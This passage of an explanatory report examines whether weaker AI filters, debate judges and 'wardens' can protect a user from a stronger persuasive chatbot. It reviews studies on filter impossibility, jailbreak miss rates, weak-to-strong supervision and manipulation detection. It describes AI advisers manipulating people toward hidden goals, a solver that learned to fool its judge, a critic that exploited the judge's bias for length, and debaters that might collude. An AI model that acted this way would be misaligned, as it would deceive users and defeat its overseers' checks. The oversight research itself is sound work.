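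Much more would be lost if the filter screened advice this way. It would pass the chatbot's $720 figure and block a colleague's remark that the nurse looks exhausted, which has no certificate but may be the most useful thing anyone says to her that week. It would also block predictions, recommendations and most moral arguments, and favour whoever can produce documents most easily. An AI system can easily attach a source to every sentence, but a colleague on her break probably won't. The filter might therefore block more of the honest human advice than of the persuader's, and the persuader's selected facts would still reach the nurse, with the filter's approval.

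A less strict filter would let everything through and put a tick beside each sentence it had verified. The nurse would lose no advice, but she might take a row of ticks as an endorsement of the whole message.

### A theorem about fast filters

Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, also co-wrote the paper with the best-known theoretical result against weak filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some AI models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. A revised version appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

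The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that any model now in use is one of them. That is a narrower result than the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) implies. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived and deliberately pathological way. They argue that filtering without access to a model's internals is still impossible in principle, and that weaknesses in cryptography that look artificial have often led to real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs that held money on the Ethereum blockchain. In the 2026 version they add that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works on every model, so a single exception defeats the guarantee. These are good reasons not to promise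 a perfect filter, but they don't show that a filter must do badly against an ordinary model, and a filter that stops most attacks may be worth having.

The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they appear. Nobody has proved this, although internet security depends on similar assumptions, and Cook notes that such assumptions would be false if P equalled NP. The same kind of hardness that leaves a weak verifier able to check a factorisation it could never have found also lets an attacker hide things from a weak filter.

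"Weaker" in the theorem means having less computing time, and the gap has to be large. If the model can use t steps, the result typically covers filters that use up to about t^ε steps, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, a model that used a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to a million. Whether the theorem covers a filter that is only ten times faster than the model depends on ε, and so on the cryptographic assumption. The theorem does not apply to a filter that is much less capable than the persuader but has plenty of time.

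The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The nurse's filter meets this condition, since it is unlikely ever to see inside her employer's chatbot. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have that access, which seems sensible, though the theorem doesn't show that access would be enough. They also conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, which is more than they proved. Such spending would also bring back the problem of trust because, as they acknowledged in 2025, a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning.

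They also tested two existing filters on 1,097 known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Llama Guard missed 34% of them and ShieldGemma missed 79%. These results are weak evidence for the theorem, because Llama Guard was larger than two of the three models it guarded, so its size relative to those models can't explain what it missed. It had 8 billion parameters, the learned numbers by which researchers measure a model's size, while those two models had 3 billion and 7 billion.

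### What carries over to a human reader

The theorem about fast filters concerns prompts entering a model, while the nurse's filter screens text leaving one. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output, which is stronger in one respect because the filter fails even if it has more computing time than the model. But that theorem defines "harm" as whatever a harmfulness measure assigns to the text, and calculating it can take far more computation than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues compare the measure to the environment, which in effect evaluates a piece of advice by what happens when someone follows it.

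They conclude that an output filter fails if it is computationally weaker than the end user or the environment. A human reader is not computationally stronger in the sense the proof needs. A message manipulates the nurse through how she thinks as she reads it and afterward, and she can't perform the enormous computation that the theorem relies on. The theorem therefore doesn't show that text that manipulates people can always get past a small filter. It applies more directly if she runs code from the message or lets her own AI assistant act on it, because a machine might do the computation.

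The nurse does have knowledge that a small filter lacks. The chatbot could remind her of her divorce by writing "after last winter", which would look harmless to the filter. The 2025 version of the paper includes a related theorem, in which a model shares a secret key with a malicious user and no filter with a realistic time limit can detect the user's harmful prompts. The nurse isn't conspiring with her chatbot, so that theorem doesn't apply to her. But she has confided in it for months, which gives them a shared background that the filter lacks. A designer could give the filter the same chat history, but the nurse would lose some privacy.

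The point about consequences does apply here. If enough nurses accept the reduced rate, the hospital may make it the normal rate, and no filter, weak or strong, could detect that by analyzing the chatbot's wording. So this limit is not a reason to prefer a strong filter.

The theorems also apply only to filters that try to separate harmful text from harmless text, or that make limited edits to text. They don't cover action rules, such as an overnight wait before the nurse can accept a shift.

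## What do experiments with weak supervisors of strong models show?

Theorems about filters describe the worst case, so they don't show how well a weak supervisor handles an ordinary strong model. Experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model or person trains or judges a more capable one, test this directly. The researchers mostly had in mind a future in which AI systems outperform the people who train them, and they often used weak AI models to stand in for those people. Protecting someone, such as a nurse, from a persuasive chatbot is a different task, so not every result carries over.

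### A student that outperforms its teacher

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small language model on questions with correct answers and had it answer new ones. They then trained a much larger model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

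The larger model outperformed its teacher in almost every test, rather than simply copying the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues named this effect weak-to-strong generalisation. Their explanation is that a large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training. The teacher's answers only need to show which task to do, and they can do that even if some are wrong.

They measured the effect as the performance gap recovered:

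performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the teacher's answers, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half, of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

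| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, and over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
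| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Rewarding confidence helped because it let the student disagree with its teacher. Without that reward, students copied some of the teacher's errors, and when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited training on the teacher's answers, the student would imitate its teacher perfectly and do no better than it. They also warn that their results may be too optimistic about AI systems more capable than people. Such systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which makes it easier to imitate human mistakes, and their most advanced knowledge may be harder to draw out.

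Later theoretical work also finds that the teacher's quality limits the result. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher must do well on new cases, its confidence must match its accuracy, and the student must not train on the teacher's answers for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups existing explanations by the advantage they attribute to the student: a greater capacity to represent the problem, training that discourages it from fitting every label, or stopping before it absorbs the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students with weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

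### Debate before a weaker judge

Other experiments measure how well a weak judge can evaluate what a strong model says. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. The method draws on the theory of interactive proofs, and its proponents hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the standard version, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time.

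*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters argued for three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if the exact words appeared there.

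| Help for the judge | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive. Each adviser drafted up to 16 arguments, and another model selected the one most likely to convince a judge, much as the attacker in the toy calculation chose among 100 drafts. This made the judge less accurate with consultants but more accurate with debaters, because in debates the side with the correct answer gained more than the side with the wrong one. The models already argued well for correct answers, so Khan and colleagues suspect that choosing among drafts mostly helped them argue for wrong ones.

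Their judges could be as capable as the debaters, and their only disadvantage was that they couldn't read the story. The verified quotations also mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges that really were less capable. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each, including reading, mathematics, logic and science. Gemini Pro 1.5 supplied the arguments, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy throughout. The more important comparison is with a judge that answers alone. Against that baseline, debate clearly helped only on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see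 the article. On other tasks, it gave judges of middling strength a small advantage or none, and Gemma 7B did better alone. On the reading tasks, every judge did best when given the article. This suggests that seeing the pay scale may help a user more than hearing two AI systems argue about it.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about as likely to agree with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

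### How the gap in capability changes the result

A judge slightly weaker than the debaters may succeed where a much weaker one fails. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly performance falls as the gap in ability widens. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a player who trails by d points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). A player 400 points behind should win one game in 11. The paper takes its ratings of general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, so a 400-point lead means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in 11.

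At that gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate a 51.7% chance of successful oversight in debate, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. In Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them, the weaker villagers would win 13.5% of the time. Both estimates come from fitted curves and already include a chain of supervisors of intermediate strength wherever one would help. Judges with greater general ability did better on most of the question sets, but the debaters' general ability hardly affected their success. A better judge is therefore worth having, but debate gives almost no protection at this gap.

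However, general ability alone doesn't determine how well a weak judge supervises a stronger model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a problem and argue for its solution before a weaker judge. They then added a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. The last column of the table gives the change in a score that weights the judge's handling of correct and incorrect solutions equally.

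| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
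| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

In the top two rows, the judge trails the stronger model by almost the same margin, but the critic helped one judge a great deal and had no significant effect on the other. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. They call their explanation a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs of models, and the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

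Very weak judges may do better if their advisers cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. Relying on agreement between advisers would also be risky if they might share an interest in misleading the judge.

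In the most recent of these experiments, human judges gained more from debate than most AI judges did. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested non-experts on obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a conversation with a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

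The human gain is real but modest, since 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did somewhat better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted. Discussion was less reliable among similar AI judges, where a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

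### Training against a weak judge

When a stronger model is rewarded for winning a weaker judge's approval, it gets many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solutions. As training went on, the judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct.

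The team then added a critic that earned rewards when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when trained on the judge's approval alone and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The critic closed about 45% of that gap. Solvers exploited an even weaker judge sooner, but another round of argument made up for this.

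The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials its objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so the team had to limit critiques to 150 words. They believe that models trained to debate will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

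### Do these results apply to a protective filter?

The student in the weak-to-strong experiments writes nothing to mislead its teacher, whereas a hostile persuader would look for messages that the filter misjudges. Debate is closer to the nurse's situation because one side must defend a falsehood. But Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues in their 2024 experiments, used models trained to be honest, which may lie badly. The accuracies they measured with debate may therefore overstate how well a filter would do against a practised deceiver. The finding that a lone consultant misleads weak judges still holds, because a better liar would presumably mislead them more. A persuader may also mislead without hostile aims. The mathematics model learned to fool its judge without being told to, and a scheduling chatbot rewarded for accepted shifts could learn to mislead nurses in the same way.

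A second difference is that the teacher in a weak-to-strong experiment changes the student, while the filter on the nurse's phone can't change her employer's chatbot. The performance gap recovered measures how good the student becomes. In the worked example, the teacher still scores 60%, so as a filter it would misjudge 40% of cases. A developer could use the method to build a filter by having a small trusted model label examples of manipulation and training a large model on the labels. The resulting filter might detect more manipulation than its teacher, but the user would again have to trust a strong model. The debate experiments are more relevant here because they measure what a weak judge concludes from a strong model's messages. Tests of wardens are more relevant still, since wardens read messages on their way to a person.

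All these experiments also need questions with known answers so that researchers can score them. A debate judge usually chooses between two answers, knowing that one is right. The nurse's filter must instead notice when a piece of advice is bad, though most advice is harmless, and there may be no agreed answer to whether she should take the shifts. Of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used, predicting which reply people prefer is the most like judging advice, and plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether their findings extend beyond programming and logic. The results are more useful for the factual parts of a message, such as the normal pay rate.

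What matters most is that nobody in the nurse's conversation gains by exposing the chatbot's errors, so her position resembles consultancy. The 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues found for human judges of debates therefore doesn't apply to her. Judges in their study reached 78% with a consultant, which was better than with no help, but they could see which quotations were genuine. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges couldn't see this and consultancy didn't help, though the questions and models were different too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier tests with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The nurse's chatbot does much the same when it leaves out the normal rate.

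A filter could take the critic's place. If the condition Elasky and colleagues found holds for people, the filter would have to be better than the nurse, not the chatbot, at recognising bad advice. A weak program can meet that standard on a narrow point. For example, the pay-rate rule flags a missing figure every time, while she may miss it after a night shift. She would still have to look up the rate, because in these experiments the critic was of little use to judges who didn't check its claims.

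A strong AI critic could cover much more, including her exhaustion. She wouldn't have to trust its aims completely if it gained by exposing the chatbot's errors, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The critic could also persuade her simply by writing at length, as the critic in the mathematics experiment did with its judge, although a very simple program could limit it to 150 words.

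## Do weaker AI filters protect people from stronger persuaders in tests?

Nobody is there to object to what the chatbot writes to the nurse, but a warden could. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave a warden to people talking to an AI adviser. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden either sends the user a private note of two or three sentences or stays silent. It can't block messages or see the adviser's private reasoning, and the user still makes the decision.

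The warden is an ordinary commercial model with about a page of instructions. It should step in when it sees false urgency, appeals to guilt, suspicious claims, pressure that grows after the user resists, or a user who seems to be giving in. It should stay silent when a request looks routine, to avoid annoying the user.

### The user study

The study had 120 participants, and each made four decisions after chats of 9 to 11 turns with an adviser. Two of each person's advisers, chosen at random, had a hidden goal, and the other two were honest. Some participants had a warden throughout and others had none. The advisers with a hidden goal ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

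Hostile advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

| Decision | What the hostile adviser wanted | Fall in its success with a warden, in points | What the warden did to honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a fund | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 | Treated honest talk of expected returns as possible manipulation |
| Setting up a coding assistant | Access to all of the user's personal files | 39 | Made users less willing to share a folder, though most offered single files instead |
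| Choosing a business plan to present | The bold plan, despite its worse odds | 38 | Moved users towards the better plan |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 (not statistically significant) | Mistook discussion of the candidates' merits for steering |

The warden's notes suggest why it helped least with hiring. In one chat about funds, it told the user to keep to an expected-value calculation that favoured a different fund. In a chat about a website project, it pointed out that the project doesn't need access to someone's whole home directory. A user can check both objections, whereas a choice between two job applicants offers no such calculation. Four decisions are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier point that a filter works best when a message contains something to check.

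A hostile adviser that succeeds 30% of the time despite a warden is still a serious risk to anyone who talks to one often. If each attempt were independent, someone with a warden would have a 77% chance of giving in at least once over four conversations, compared with 99% without one.

Honest advisers also did worse with a warden. Their success rate, meaning how often the user made the better decision, fell by 8.6 points. Participants still rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5.

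The much larger fall for hostile advisers is weaker evidence than it looks that the warden could tell them from honest ones, because no group in the study decided without an adviser. Suppose that people choose well 75% of the time on their own, 85% with an honest adviser and 35% with a hostile one. A warden that made everyone ignore their adviser would bring both groups to 75%. That would be a 40-point change for hostile advisers and only a 10-point change for honest ones, which is close to the actual result, even though this warden couldn't tell them apart at all.

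The wardens' notes are better evidence. In simulations, wardens sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about hostile advisers as about honest ones, so they were not equally suspicious of both.

### Does a stronger warden do better?

Those simulations come from COAX-Bench, a set of 14 decisions that Wachowiak and colleagues released with their study. AI models play every part, including the person the adviser tries to persuade. The researchers ranked three models by capability from each of seven families, such as GPT and Claude. The strongest played the hostile adviser, the weakest played the person, and all three took turns as the warden.

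| Warden | Hostile adviser's success | Reduction, in points | Share of the strong warden's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | – | – |
| Weak (same model as the person) | 13.5% | 21.2 | 89% |
| Middling | 12.8% | 21.9 | 92% |
| Strong (same model as the adviser) | 10.8% | 23.9 | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from having any warden at all, since the weak warden gave about 89% (21.2 / 23.9) of the protection that the strong one gave. The difference is larger when measured by the attacks that got through, which were 13.5% with the weak warden and 10.8% with the strong one, or a quarter more with the weak one.

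This is surprising because the weak warden was no more capable than the model it protected. In the debate experiments, a critic helped when it recognised errors better than the judge did. Here, the same model often gave in when it held the conversation itself, but it gave good advice when its only job was to watch for manipulation.

If wardens help by watching for the right things, people could perhaps do the watching themselves. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this by removing the warden and telling the simulated person to be sceptical and look for warning signs such as urgency, flattery and unverifiable claims. This instruction worked about as well as some wardens, though several other wardens worked better. The instruction is free, and anyone can read it in a minute and see that it has no aims of its own, so a warden is worth using only if it protects people better than the instruction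 does.

The closest test with people is *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Some participants read a general warning before chatting with an AI that was trying to change their views, and others read no warning. According to the title, the warning helped. A fixed warning needs no capability, so it is the least capable kind of filter.

In a further simulation, hostile advisers succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain what was wrong in the conversation than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. Among the small wardens tested against the three most successful advisers (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B best balanced stopping hostile advisers with sparing honest ones. Gemma 3 4B has 4 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, so a user wouldn't have to send her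 private conversations to another company.

Real people may not respond to wardens as these models did. On the four decisions from the user study, the simulated people followed warnings about hostile advisers far more closely than real participants did. Wachowiak and colleagues present COAX-Bench as a way to compare wardens rather than to estimate how easily people give in. The 89% is therefore good evidence that weak wardens can spot the attacks in these tests, but it doesn't reliably show how many people would act on their warnings.

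### When a warden does more harm than good

A warden prevents some bad decisions when the adviser is hostile and spoils some good ones when the adviser is honest, so its value depends on how common hostile advisers are. Let p be the share of conversations with a hostile adviser. Over 100 conversations, the results of the user study imply that a warden prevents 35.0p successful manipulations and costs 8.6(1 − p) good decisions. If the two harms are equally bad, it breaks even when

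35.0p = 8.6(1 − p)

which gives p = 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%. If fewer than one adviser in five is hostile, this warden does more harm than good.

Being manipulated is often worse than missing good advice. If it is k times worse, the break-even point becomes p = 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0k). The same formula applies to the simulations, where wardens cut hostile success by 22.3 points on average and honest success by 14.8.

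| How much worse manipulation is than a false alarm | Break-even share of hostile advisers, user study | Break-even share, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times worse | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 times worse | 0.2% | 0.7% |

These figures are rough, mainly because the study was small. If the groups with and without a warden were equal in size, each had about 120 conversations with honest advisers, and the 8.6-point figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With equal harms, the break-even point could be anywhere from near zero to about 35%.

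Every departure from the honest adviser's goal also counts as a loss in the 8.6 points, although a user who uploads one file instead of opening a folder has arguably lost nothing. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time false alarms waste and the worry they cause even when they don't change a decision.

Nobody has measured how many AI advisers are hostile, and most everyday chats about recipes or spreadsheets probably fall below all of these thresholds. But users don't have to run a warden in every conversation. The nurse could switch it on only when the adviser's owner gains from her decision, as her employer does when she accepts a low-paid shift. She would still need to consider k, because if the shifts are a fair offer and she needs the money, a false alarm could harm her as much as manipulation would.

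### Detectors that can't predict how far beliefs move

An experiment published two months before *LLM Wardens* seems to contradict it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In most conditions the model had a hidden aim, which was harmful for some participants and benevolent for others. Before and after the chat, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, such as the belief that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

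Shen and colleagues then took the prompts from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion and had GPT-4o use them to score every conversation. They compared nine resulting scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Eight of the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, and none of those eight was distinguishable from zero. The ninth score, an overall persuasiveness rating from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14. This matches what Akbulut and colleagues found about manipulative cues.

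Models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly where a person's belief would end up. Four models read each transcript and the person's starting rating, and their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. In the toy calculation about repeated messages, a filter's skill was this same kind of correlation, and the weakest filter's was 0.3. But that calculation scored single messages, while these models read the whole conversation.

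Even these predictions are not yet accurate enough for a filter to tell which users are about to give in. The best model was off by 14.3 points on average. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change every time would have been nearly as accurate. Part of the correlation may also come from the starting rating, because a person who begins at 95 has little room to move up.

### How both results can hold

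A warning can be useful without predicting how far anyone's belief will move. Suppose ten people talk to hostile advisers and five of them would give in. If a warden warns all ten, its warnings don't predict belief change at all, but they prevent every manipulation if those five heed them. Shen and colleagues similarly describe the existing detectors as classifiers of language rather than predictors of behaviour, and they don't claim that the detectors fail at classifying language.

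The two experiments also gave their filters different material. The wardens read conversations about decisions designed to have a better answer, and they could sometimes identify it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* studied beliefs about more open questions, such as whether AI can provide emotional support. Some of its advisers used manipulative tactics for a benevolent aim, so a filter that detects such tactics would flag conversations that did people no harm.

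A warden can't tell which people are about to give in, so it has to warn nearly everyone whose adviser looks suspicious. It will interrupt many users who would have been fine, and the false alarms that set the break-even point are hard to avoid.

### How accurate the detectors are

Manipulative text is difficult to recognise, even when a filter doesn't have to predict its effect. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested detectors on five AI models' replies, some of which exploited a customer's vulnerability. Simple programs that look only at which words a reply contains were right about 64% of the time. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, reached 79% after training on examples, and nearly 82% when it could also read the customer's message.

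So an old, small model can do far better than a list of suspicious words. But if only 2% of replies were manipulative, as in the earlier example of false warnings, and a detector was right 82% of the time on manipulative and non-manipulative replies alike, about 11 out of 12 of its flags would be wrong.

Naming the tactic is even harder. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried to use an AI classifier to label the tactics and hidden incentives in an adviser's replies. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, but their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which left no clear standard for a classifier to learn from. The classifier's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11, little better than chance, and the team abandoned it.

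### Later user studies

Smith and colleagues then asked how much a good detector would help if one existed. They made the hostile adviser write down its tactic and aim before each reply, and built the warnings from those notes. After the third reply, users saw a notice that the adviser could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the manipulative replies, and users could click to see the tactic and the hidden incentive.

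The study's 488 participants moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief their adviser was promoting when they had no warnings, and 3.3 points when they had them, a 78% reduction. This shows that people can use accurate warnings, and that protection depends heavily on detection. But a real persuader won't reveal its plan, and every adviser in the study was hostile, so the effect of false warnings is unknown. They might be convincing too, since none of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a warning outright.

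*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model as the detector. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with GPT-4o. A script made 10 of its 28 replies flatter the user, favour a brand or steer them in some other way. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, checked each reply, and a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the model detected steering.

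People without any protection followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, while those who could read and dismiss the dog's warnings followed 53.7%. On one choice, half of the unprotected group picked a hotel that cost more and had a lower rating than its neighbour, compared with 13% of the group with warnings. Two other groups, who read a briefing about such tactics beforehand, followed about 60%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

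The researchers had expected warnings to work better if users had to write a reply to each one before continuing. Those users followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate in either the unprotected group or the group that could dismiss the warnings. With 30 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm, but it gives no reason to make warnings more burdensome.

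The warnings worked even though many were wrong. When the researchers chose Llama from nine candidates, it agreed with the script on 92% of replies, but during the experiment it agreed on only about 80%. For users who could dismiss warnings, nearly a third of the alerts were on replies that were supposed to be harmless. The script is an imperfect guide, though, because GPT-4o sometimes failed to follow it. Users may also not have understood what they were resisting. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, and the warnings didn't make them more aware of manipulation afterwards. A warden may therefore change users' decisions without teaching them to resist manipulation on their own.

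Neither experiment repeats the design of *LLM Wardens*, which the lead author's website lists as a preprint. In *AI Watchdog*, a separate model that only warns again reduced how often people followed bad advice, which supports the central result of *LLM Wardens*. *AI Watchdog* provides less evidence about weak filters, because Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o are fairly close in ability. It also didn't measure whether people rejected good advice from an honest adviser, so the 8.6 points from 120 participants remain the only estimate of that drawback in people.

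### The persuaders in these tests

None of these studies describes a persuader that trained against the filter or adapted to it. The published instructions for the adviser in *LLM Wardens* tell it to persuade the other party but don't mention a warden. Weak wardens may have done so well because the advisers weren't trying to get past them. The claim that recognising manipulation takes as much skill as producing it applies to manipulation designed to pass inspection, and these advisers had no reason to avoid obvious pressure. One tried to promote the bold business plan through guilt and peer pressure, tactics a warden can spot without much skill.

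The gap in ability between the warden and the persuader was also small in the user study with real people. Gemini 2.5 Flash is one generation older than Gemini 3 Flash, so the study doesn't show that a much weaker warden can protect a person. The larger gaps appear only in the simulations.

The conversations lasted about ten turns, with an adviser the user had never met. In some chats, the hostile adviser received the user's personality scores and a few answers about programming and investing, but this made no significant difference. The nurse has confided in her chatbot for months, which gives it far more information about her than a questionnaire would.

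The user study also did not test a warden against a persuader known to be better than people. Two of the models that out-argued champion debaters, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played hostile advisers in the simulations. But the instructions limited each message to two to four sentences, so the models could not produce the volume of text that seems to have given AI its lead over the debaters. A warden that writes two or three sentences at a time could answer only a few of the claims made by a persuader writing at full length.

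## Can checks on who sent a message, or how it was made, stop persuasion?

A warden has to judge what the persuader writes, so its task gets harder as the persuader writes better and faster. An origin check does not require judging the argument, so a short program can carry it out reliably against a far more capable persuader.

### How a digital signature works

Suppose the nurse's union sends its members the normal pay rate for extra shifts, and her phone needs to confirm the message came from the union. The union makes two numbers, called keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other. It uses the secret key to sign its messages, and the phone can use the public key to check a signature but not to produce one.

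The number 10,403 from the earlier example about factors can illustrate one common method, RSA. The union picks the primes 101 and 103 and publishes their product, 10,403, along with the number 7. It uses the two primes to calculate a secret number, 3,643, which reverses the effect of 7. Signing and checking then take four steps.

1. The union's program applies a public rule that reduces the message to a short number, called a hash. Say the hash is 3,876.
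2. The program raises 3,876 to the power 3,643, divides by 10,403 and keeps the remainder, which is 12. This is the signature, and the union sends it with the message.
3. The nurse's phone applies the same public rule to the message it received and also gets 3,876.
4. The phone raises 12 to the power 7, which gives 35,831,808, and divides by 10,403. The remainder is 3,876, so the signature matches the message.

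If someone alters the pay rate on the way, the hash changes and the match fails. To sign the altered message, a forger would need the secret number, and the obvious way to get it is to find the two primes. That is easy for 10,403 but impractical with known methods when each prime has 300 digits. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is as true for AI systems as for people. A forger could instead invent a signature and work out which hash it fits, but would then need a message with that hash. Cryptographers design the hashing rules so that nobody can find one in practice. An AI system that discovered a fast way to factor large numbers would break RSA, but skill at persuasion wouldn't help it discover one.

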